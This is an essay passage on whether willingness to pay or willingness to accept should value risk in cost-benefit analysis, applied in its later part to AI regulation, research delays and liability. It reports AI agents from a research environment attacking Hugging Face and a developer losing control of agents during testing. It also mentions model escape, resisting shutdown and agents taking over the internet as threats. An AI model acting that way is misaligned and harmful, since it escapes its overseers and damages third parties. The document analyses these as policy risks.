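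This rule is attractive because it keeps the analysis consistent with the law. A thief might want a great deal of money to return a stolen bicycle, but no government would count that sum as a cost of recovering the bicycle.

But governments often commission an analysis to help decide what rights people should have. An analyst who assumes that the residents have no right to clean air will use their WTP, arrive at a low value for clean air, and may advise against giving them the right. Assuming that they do have the right could lead to the opposite advice. For a new kind of risk, the law may not say who is entitled to what, and then analysts cannot use the rule to choose a measure.

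### Following what people regard as normal

Knetsch and colleagues think the choice of measure should depend on the state that people treat as normal, whether or not they have a legal right to it. They give the example of drivers stuck behind an overturned truck. Most analysts would measure the value of clearing the road by what the drivers would pay. But the drivers probably regard an open road as normal, so clearing it ends a loss. On this view, the value of clearing it is the least the drivers would accept in compensation for leaving it blocked.

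The argument is stronger when the harm is an assault. An analyst who values stopping a beating at what the victim would pay is treating being beaten as the victim's normal condition. Knetsch and colleagues conclude that WTA is the right measure for causing, preventing and repairing a harm. WTP is right for real gains, such as a new recreation center, and for the loss of something people had regarded as a bonus.

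They apply the same reasoning to accidents. Drivers know that some of them will crash but still think of a journey without a crash as normal, so the value of a safer road is the payment they would demand to go without it. The reasoning also holds when a policy removes only part of a harm, because cleaning up half of an oil spill still reduces a loss.

If Knetsch and colleagues are right, the usual practice allows too much harm and does too little to prevent it. They mention a 1991 analysis of air pollution around Los Angeles, in which the costs of control may have outweighed the benefits. It measured the benefits by people's WTP for fewer illnesses and symptoms. Using WTA might have changed the result, but Knetsch and colleagues have no WTA estimates to confirm this.

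Knetsch and colleagues argue that adapting to a harm makes it less serious without changing what people regard as normal, in reply to the objection that a polluted city eventually becomes normal to people who get used to it. They cite a survey in which transportation experts and students chose between ending a detour caused by a failed bridge and improving a road. The two projects cost the same and would save the same amount of travel time. Both groups strongly preferred to end the detour, which suggests that they still regarded a working bridge as normal. The survey is only indirect evidence about health risks, since the loss of a bridge is sudden and visible, while many risks build up slowly.

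The rule is harder to apply when people disagree about what is normal. Whittington and colleagues imagine a government that once promised free piped water. Three-quarters of the population have given up on the promise and would pay for a connection. The other quarter still regard piped water as their right and would want compensation to go without it.

Suppose there are 1,000 households. Each of the 750 in the majority would pay $100 for the system, and each of the 250 in the minority would want $500 to go without it. The system's total value is then $75,000 plus $125,000, or $200,000, with nearly two-thirds coming from the minority. If the system cost $150,000, it would pass the cost-benefit test, but the government could collect no more than $75,000 from households that were willing to pay.

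Whittington and colleagues point out that the majority could reasonably call this unfair, since their preferences would count for less only because they had stopped expecting the water. A government could decide that the minority's reference point is illegitimate and use WTP for everyone, but that would require a judgment about entitlement, which Knetsch's rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Whittington and colleagues recommend using focus groups and interviews to find out what people regard as normal before writing a survey. They also say that researchers have not systematically tested whether people's idea of normal differs from their current situation. They suspect WTP is the right measure in most existing surveys, since these often concern public goods that people have never had. Knetsch and colleagues would accept WTP for a new park, but not for cleaner air in a city where people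 regard clean air as normal.

### Keeping WTP as the default

The economist Kip Viscusi, whose surveys on household chemicals and tap water found some of the gaps described earlier, would keep WTP as the usual measure. He argues that policy starts from the present baseline and that most safety rules reduce a risk people already face. He also asks whether reference effects result from error. If people demand large sums to accept a small new risk because they misjudge it, a government that used their WTA would build that mistake into its policy.

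That could lead to more deaths. Suppose a government values preventing a death at $10 million when the risk is old and $50 million when it is new. It would spend $40 million to prevent one death from a new risk, but would reject a measure that prevented one death from an old risk for $12 million. The $40 million could have paid for three of the $12 million measures and prevented three deaths.

The argument from the baseline doesn't always favor WTP, however. *Circular No. A-4* (2023), guidance for American agencies from the White House Office of Management and Budget, covers decisions to repeal regulations as well as to create them. If a government repeals a limit on pollution, the baseline includes that limit, so residents would lose protection they already have. By Viscusi's reasoning, the analyst should then consider their WTA.

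Using the present as the baseline can also reward whoever acts first. If the chemical company starts using its process before the government has considered it, the residents' claim shrinks from $2.5 million to $500,000, even though the process and the illness are the same. Knetsch's rule avoids this problem as long as the residents still think of the cleaner air as normal.

Whether the gap is an error is partly a question of fact. Kim, Kling and Zhao (2015), in *Understanding Behavioral Explanations of the WTP-WTA Divergence Through a Neoclassical Lens*, argue that knowing what causes the gap can help analysts choose a measure. If residents ask for $2,500 because they are haggling, an analyst should not take the figure at face value. If they ask for it because the extra risk would make their lives that much worse, ignoring the figure would leave out a real harm. If they would accept less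 once they knew more about the process, it might be better for the government to fund research before deciding.

Vossler (2020) provides some evidence that survey design is partly responsible for the gap between WTA and WTP. Among respondents who thought the survey was at least moderately likely to have consequences, WTA was close to WTP. This suggests that some large gaps come from people who don't take the question seriously. But this can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears when people trade real goods for real money, as in the experiments with safer lunches.

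### When the same people gain and lose

James Hammitt, the economist who reviewed the evidence with Tunçel, argues that it matters whether the people who benefit from a policy also bear its risks. Suppose the 1,000 residents own the chemical company, and each would get $1,000 a year from the new process. They would reject it if the company proposed it, because they want $2,500 to accept the risk. But they would keep the process if it were already running, because they would pay only $500 to stop it.

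Both decisions involve the same two outcomes, one with the money and the risk and one with neither. Hammitt argues that the residents' preference between those outcomes cannot depend on which question they are asked, just as a consistent person gives one break-even risk for a fixed pair of futures. If their answers conflict, at least one answer doesn't reflect their preference. An analyst who picks WTP or WTA by a general rule might pick the wrong one, so it would be better to show the residents both outcomes and ask them to choose.

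Knetsch could reply that the residents' feelings about the process might depend on where they started. People who lose clean air may be more unhappy than people who never had it, even if both groups end up breathing the same air. But this reply is strongest in the short run. If both groups felt the same after ten years, the starting point would be a poor reason to give them permanently different policies.

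When the gainers and losers are different people, Hammitt thinks the real issue is whether the harm is justified. Even if the company would gain far more than the residents would pay to stop it, that doesn't justify making them ill without their consent. A high WTA doesn't show that the harm is wrong either, since residents could also demand a large payment to put up with an ugly but harmless building.

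This is a sensible warning against letting a compensation test settle a moral question, but it leaves governments with a practical problem. Almost every road, factory and medicine exposes someone to a risk for another person's benefit, and governments can't ban them all. Even after they decide that a harm is justifiable in principle, they need to put a value on it to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

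### How the gains and losses are spread

The gap between WTP and WTA matters more when a policy harms some people while helping others. The economist Zachary Brown connected the gap to this mix of harms and benefits in a 2022 article in the *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management*.

Imagine two policies that cost the government nothing. One slightly reduces the risk of illness for 1,000 people. The other reduces it by the same amount for 2,000 people and increases it by that amount for 1,000 others. Both prevent the same number of illnesses on average. If each person would pay $500 for the reduction and want $2,500 to accept the increase or go without the reduction, the results are:

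| Policy | Kaldor test | Hicks test |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces risk for 1,000 people | Passes, because nobody loses | Passes, because nobody loses |
| Reduces risk for 2,000 and raises it for 1,000 | Fails, because gainers would pay $1 million and losers want $2.5 million | Passes, because losers would pay $500,000 and gainers want $5 million |

An analyst who multiplied the average change in risk by a single VSL would treat the two policies as equal. That may be right for someone who cares only about the number of illnesses, but it leaves out the 1,000 people who will be worse off under one of the policies and may object.

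Poor people can't pay as much for safety as rich people, so WTP gives their health less weight. Liscow and Sunstein argue in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis* that analysis based on efficiency can be inequitable and can fail to identify the policies that most improve wellbeing. Some economists therefore give a dollar of benefit more weight when it goes to a poorer person. Hahn and Muller note that a policy can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test but fail once the analyst applies these weights.

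If the company's owners were four times as rich as the residents, and the worth of a dollar were inversely proportional to income, each of the residents' dollars would count as four. Their $500,000 would then have a weighted value of $2 million, exceeding the company's $1 million gain, and the process would fail the cost-benefit test even with WTP. Using WTA would not correct for income in the same way, because it would raise the value of safety for rich and poor residents alike, perhaps by more for the rich.

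### What official guidance recommends

Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that American federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. OMB oversees these assessments and publishes Circular A-4, which tells agencies how to do them. In the 2003 version, OMB described WTP as generally the most appropriate measure of what people would give up for a benefit. It accepted that WTA could also be valid but considered WTP easier to measure.

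OMB replaced that version in November 2023. The new version referred to both measures when it warned against ranking policies by the ratio of benefits to costs. Suppose a project has benefits worth $3 million, costs $500,000 to build, and imposes a harm that people value at $1 million. The ratio is 4 if the analyst subtracts the harm from the benefits and 2 if the analyst adds it to the costs, but the net benefit is $1.5 million either way. The new version also let agencies give extra weight to effects on poorer people.

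The revised Circular A-4 was to apply from March 1, 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. People who commented on the revision have continued to debate it. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of OMB's 2023 draft, supports updating the guidance, with some reservations, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

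The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also favored WTP in its 2000 guidelines. Knetsch and colleagues quote its explanation that WTP is "often easier to measure and estimate". For illness, the EPA's preferred measure was WTP to reduce the risk. The British Treasury's Green Book, which covers the appraisal of public policies and projects, recognizes both WTP and WTA as values that researchers can estimate with surveys.

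WTP is easier to measure, which would be a good reason to use it if the two figures were nearly equal, as economists once expected. That reason is much weaker when WTA is several times higher. In 1993, a panel advising the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration on surveys about environmental damage recommended WTP for a different reason, calling it the "conservative choice" because it produces a lower value. Whittington and colleagues call this reasoning odd, since the panel didn't explain why a lower value would be better. A low figure reduces the risk of charging a polluter too much, but it increases the risk of allowing too much pollution.

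Whittington and colleagues give several other reasons why researchers avoid WTA questions. Respondents have little incentive to name the lowest amount they would accept, and more of them protest or refuse to answer. Researchers are often unsure which situations call for WTA. Governments may not want to raise the subject of compensation they don't intend to pay. Whittington and colleagues report that people in South Asia have moved to the sites of planned dams to claim compensation when the reservoir floods their homes. Some governments also commission surveys to find out how much they could charge for a service, which only WTP can show.

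Some of these problems have partial solutions. A researcher can offer a fixed sum and ask for a yes or no, so that respondents don't have to name a price. Whittington and colleagues also suggest asking whether people would accept payment to delay a project. A delay is more believable than a cancellation, and it may provoke fewer protests.

An analyst may need a WTA figure but have no reliable way to get one. Brown and Gregory (1999), in *Why the WTA - WTP disparity matters*, warned that using WTP where WTA is appropriate tends to undervalue environmental assets, but acknowledged that credible methods for estimating WTA were lacking. Using WTP instead leaves the uncertainty in place, because it assumes that the ratio of WTA to WTP is 1.

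Analysts can get around the problem by working out how large the gap would have to be to change the decision. In 2023 OMB suggested this kind of threshold analysis for important effects that agencies can't express in money, and it would work for WTA too. In the chemical company example, the residents would pay $500 each and the company would gain $1,000 per resident, so the switch fails the Kaldor test only if WTA is more than twice WTP. It fails at the average ratio of 5 for health and safety, and narrowly passes at the ratio of 1.9 for routine healthcare. The analyst therefore needs only good evidence on whether the ratio is above or below 2, not an exact WTA.

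## Which question fits which AI policy decision

Approving an AI system that adds to the risk of catastrophe means the public takes on more risk, so the natural measure is the public's willingness to accept (WTA). Willingness to pay (WTP) fits public spending to reduce an existing risk. Restrictions on AI are harder to classify, because some take away benefits people already have and others delay benefits nobody has yet. People also disagree about whether the danger already exists, which can change which measure applies.

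| Decision | Starting point | Who gains | Who bears the risk or cost | Who holds the entitlement | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a more capable system | The system is not in use | Its developer and users | Everyone | The public, if people have a right to be free of new risks | WTA for the added risk |
| Public spending on safety research | The risk exists | Everyone at risk | Taxpayers | Unclear | WTP for the reduction in risk |
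| Restricting a system in use | People have the benefits and the risk | Everyone at risk | Users | Disputed | WTP for safety, WTA for the lost benefits |
| Delaying a future system | People have neither | Everyone at risk | People who would have benefited sooner | Nobody has a right to the benefits | WTA for the risk, WTP for the benefits |
| Liability after harm | The victim's life before the harm | The victim, who receives compensation | The company that pays | The victim | WTA for the harm |

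The table gives two measures for some decisions because safety and AI's benefits are separate goods. Treating a policy as removing AI, rather than refusing to add it, favors AI because it lowers the value placed on safety and raises the value placed on the benefits.

### Approving a more capable system

A developer profits from a new release and its users get better services, but everyone bears the added risk, including people who never use AI. If the public has a right to be free of that risk, the government should ask what people would want in return for taking it on.

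American law does not clearly assign that right, and two recent proposals would assign it in opposite ways. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has circulated a draft bill under which a model could go ahead unless the government persuaded a federal court to block it. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

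*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, starts from the opposite position. It would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. A model whose safety is uncertain would stay off the market under this bill but would usually be allowed under Anthropic's draft, so Anthropic's draft in effect gives the entitlement to the developer.

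The thresholds in Anthropic's draft concern the size and timing of a harm, while a break-even risk is a probability. A 5% chance of human extinction over the next ten years means about 400 million expected deaths, but a court might not consider that harm imminent. Critics also object that the draft doesn't provide for licensing the independent evaluators who would check models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. That would also be a problem for the take-on question, because people can't sensibly accept a risk if they don't trust the estimate of its size.

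An opponent of WTA would reply that some people refuse any risk, so a rule requiring everyone's agreement would block every new system. Using the median answer avoids this but overrides the people who refuse. Another objection is that a new system might make the world safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly. If a system added one percentage point of risk and removed two, it would reduce risk overall, so approving it would not be a take-on decision. But the developer would supply much of the evidence for that reduction and would have a strong reason to exaggerate it.

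Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This matters for approval because a risk below the break-even level can still be needlessly high. In the worked example where AI doubles consumption, an AI future with a 5% risk is worth about 6.18, compared with 6 for the future without AI. If more careful development cut the risk to 2% but sacrificed 3% of the benefits, the AI future would be worth about 6.36. A regulator who compared only the 5% version with no AI would approve it and miss the better option.

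### Paying for safety research

When a government funds research on an existing danger, taxpayers give up money for a lower risk. Jones (2025) models this kind of trade-off.

An opponent would say that the companies creating the danger should pay. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a similar position in a lawsuit against OpenAI. His office argued in its announcement of the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that Californians should not have to pay for their own protection against the company's experiments.

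Who should pay for safety research is a separate question from what safety is worth. A government could tax developers to fund the research and still value the results at the public's WTP. The objection supports WTA only if people were already entitled to the safety that the research would restore. Developers do pay for some of this work. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

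For research spending, though, the choice of measure may hardly matter. A $100 billion program, the amount Jones called straightforward to justify, would cost about $300 per American. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, it is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 30 in a million. If WTA is five times WTP, using WTA lowers that threshold to 6 in a million. The two measures lead to different decisions only if the true effect lies between those figures. Nobody can predict the results of safety research that precisely, so it would be more useful to find out whether the research works.

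### Restricting systems that people already use

People who would lose an AI system they use will probably value it at their WTA, which may be far more than they would have paid to get it. On Knetsch's view, WTA is the right measure of their loss if they regard having the system as normal, as many users would. They don't need a legal right to keep it, which they rarely have because companies can usually withdraw their products.

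The experiment by Collis and Brynjolfsson valued that loss at $97 billion a year for 82 million American users. As calculated earlier, a user who considered only her own safety would give up these services to escape a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 8,500. But the risk affects the whole population, and if the analyst counts the safety of all 340 million Americans, giving up the services becomes worthwhile at about 1 in 35,000. If the analyst also values the services at what users would pay for them, a tenth as much, the threshold falls to 1 in 350,000.

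One dispute over the Sanders-Casar bill is whether it would take away existing benefits or only prevent future ones. The bill would cover systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If that is right, an analyst should value current users' losses at their WTA. If the definition covers only future systems, most of the benefits lost would be ones that people don't have yet.

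A restriction may also remove very little that users value. Sanders and Casar want the new agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. Hardly anyone would demand $98 a month to give up those capabilities, so the relevant WTA is for any useful services lost along with them.

Someone who favors strict rules would object that WTA rewards companies for moving fast, since a developer that signs up 100 million people before the government acts has given all of them something to lose. This is a good reason to regulate early, but the users' losses are still real. A government could treat the amount by which WTA exceeds WTP as a temporary cost of adjustment, count it in full for a year or two, and then use WTP.

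### Delaying systems that nobody has yet

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the first major stage of building a model, for its next generation of Claude. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas reports that Anthropic's current models remained available. Customers will get the next model later than they might have, but they have not lost anything they use.

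This distinction can greatly change the estimated cost. Suppose a customer would pay $10 a month for the improvements in the next model, but would want $100 a month to give them up once she had them. Waiting six weeks costs her about $14 if the analyst uses her WTP and about $140 using her WTA. Since she has never had the improvements, $14 is the more reasonable figure.

Anthropic itself may lose something it already has. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company's loss is mostly money, so there is no reason to expect a large gap between its WTA and WTP.

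Jones also cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the possible harm is irreversible.

Some people would see a delay in AI's benefits as a loss rather than a missed bonus. A patient who expects AI to produce a cure next year may already think of that cure as hers, so hearing that it will arrive too late would feel like losing it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes losing a parent to a disease that became curable a few years later. For people who already count on such benefits, WTA may be a better measure of the cost of delay, even though the AI system doesn't exist yet.

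Critics on the other side think the delay is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and wants the car to stop. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the model's first 14 days, which Häggström likens to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

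Their disagreement with Amodei is mainly about how much a delay would improve safety, and choosing between WTP and WTA can't settle that. In the worked example, giving up 3% of the benefits to cut the risk from 5% to 4.9% is slightly worse than not delaying, but giving up 10% to cut it to 1% is much better. If safety research needs several years to produce results, a long delay could be worthwhile even though a short one isn't.

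### Compensation after harm

When a company injures someone, a court that awards compensation usually tries to restore her to the position she was in before. The payment that would leave her just as well off is her WTA for the harm. She was entitled not to be injured, and few people would argue that damages should depend on what she could have paid the company to avoid the injury.

California's case against OpenAI shows that much of AI liability may concern something other than compensation. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's research environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*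 (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. The remedies listed in the complaint's title do not include damages for victims. The profits are the company's gain, which may have little to do with what anyone else would have accepted. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026), four nonprofits also ask for a court order against five AI companies.

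Compensation would probably do little in a case like this, because damages for the actual harm would be almost nothing. Amodei notes that the attack hurt no one and caused minimal economic damage, but warns that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose the incident exposed every American to a one-in-a-million risk of death (an invented figure). With a VSL of $10 million, that risk was worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion in total. If WTA is five times WTP, the total rises to $17 billion.

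The law can protect a right with damages or with a court order. If the only penalty is damages, a company can cause the harm and pay the amount a court sets. If a court order forbids the harm, the company needs the right holder's consent, at a price the right holder chooses. A court order therefore protects people whose WTA is higher than any court would award, including people who would refuse at any price.

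A defendant would object that victims can exaggerate their WTA, and a court has no reliable way to check. That is a reason to use standard values for injuries, though they will undercompensate some victims. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri instead told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

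Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion can pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat of liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Human extinction would leave no victims to compensate and no courts, so governments have to deal with that risk in advance.

### Does the risk already exist?

The argument for treating AI risk as part of the present baseline is that the risk seems to be growing without any new decision by the public. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

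If the risk from AI will grow unless people act, slowing AI means paying to prevent a loss. Viscusi says the same of climate policy, where the danger will increase unless people bear the cost of reducing emissions. This baseline favors using willingness to pay, the lower figure. In his tap-water survey with Huber, people who had to choose between a higher bill and a higher risk put almost the same value on safety as people who could pay to reduce their risk.

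The comparison with climate change is weak because past emissions have already warmed the planet, while a model that nobody has trained can't harm anyone. Companies decide whether to build each new model, and Anthropic's delay shows that a company can wait. If no system capable of causing a catastrophe exists yet, building one imposes a new risk, so the public's WTA is the right measure.

Much of this dispute goes away once it is clear who is deciding. A developer can choose whether to train its next model, so the risk from that model is new. The American government can't directly control Chinese developers, so it has to treat some of the risk from their systems as given. But it can stop American companies, so when it lets them add risk, it accepts that risk on the public's behalf. If governments could act together, they could control nearly all of the future risk.

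An international agreement therefore affects the choice of measure. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations succeeded, the two countries could accept or refuse a risk that each had regarded as unavoidable.

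Developers can also use the baseline to make their contributions look small. Suppose five companies are racing to build a system, and together they create a 5% risk of catastrophe. If one drops out, the others continue and the risk falls only to 4.9%, so each company can truthfully claim to add just 0.1 percentage points. Those contributions sum to 0.5 points, yet if all five stopped, the 5% risk would disappear. A regulator that considered the companies one at a time might approve every one of them, even if the public would not accept a 5% risk. The regulator should ask the take-on question about all five together.

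### Risks that people never agreed to

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette with everyone on Earth. One bullet in six chambers is a 16.7% risk, and in the worked example no payment is enough once the risk reaches 1 in 7. But Russell objects to the lack of permission as well as the odds. With one bullet in a thousand chambers, many people might take the gamble for twice their income, but the person holding the gun would still have no right to decide for them.

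On this view, creating large benefits does not give developers the right to impose a risk. WTA is the price at which someone would agree to the risk, which is different from her actually agreeing. A surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if she would have said yes. The Kaldor test is even further from consent, because it requires only that the gainers could compensate the losers.

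Applied strictly, the argument would rule out too much, because any one person could forbid cars and power stations, which kill people who never agreed to the danger. Societies usually rely on elections and laws instead. These provide a weaker kind of consent, but a company that decides alone doesn't have even that. Amodei accepts that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Even a national vote would leave out most of the people at risk, since they live in other countries.

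Supporters of faster development reply that delay also causes deaths, among people who never agreed to wait for a cure. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development but not stop it, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and that not building it would deprive humanity of benefits.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a fifth of those deaths, and a delay postponed that benefit by the same length of time, each year of delay would result in 12 million more deaths, or about 0.15% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points. The threshold is about 0.017 points for a six-week delay and about 1.5 points for a ten-year delay.

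These thresholds probably overstate the harm of delay, because many of the people new cures would save are old, while extinction would also kill children. They are still low enough that a delay of a year or two is easy to justify if it greatly reduces a risk of several percent, as Amodei thinks it could. But a delay that achieved nothing would do serious harm, and its defenders can't dismiss the deaths as the loss of benefits that nobody had yet.

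The reply is weaker as an argument against asking for consent. It gives the public a reason to choose faster development without giving a company the authority to make that choice for them. In a public decision, the patients with the most to gain from speed could vote to take the risk.
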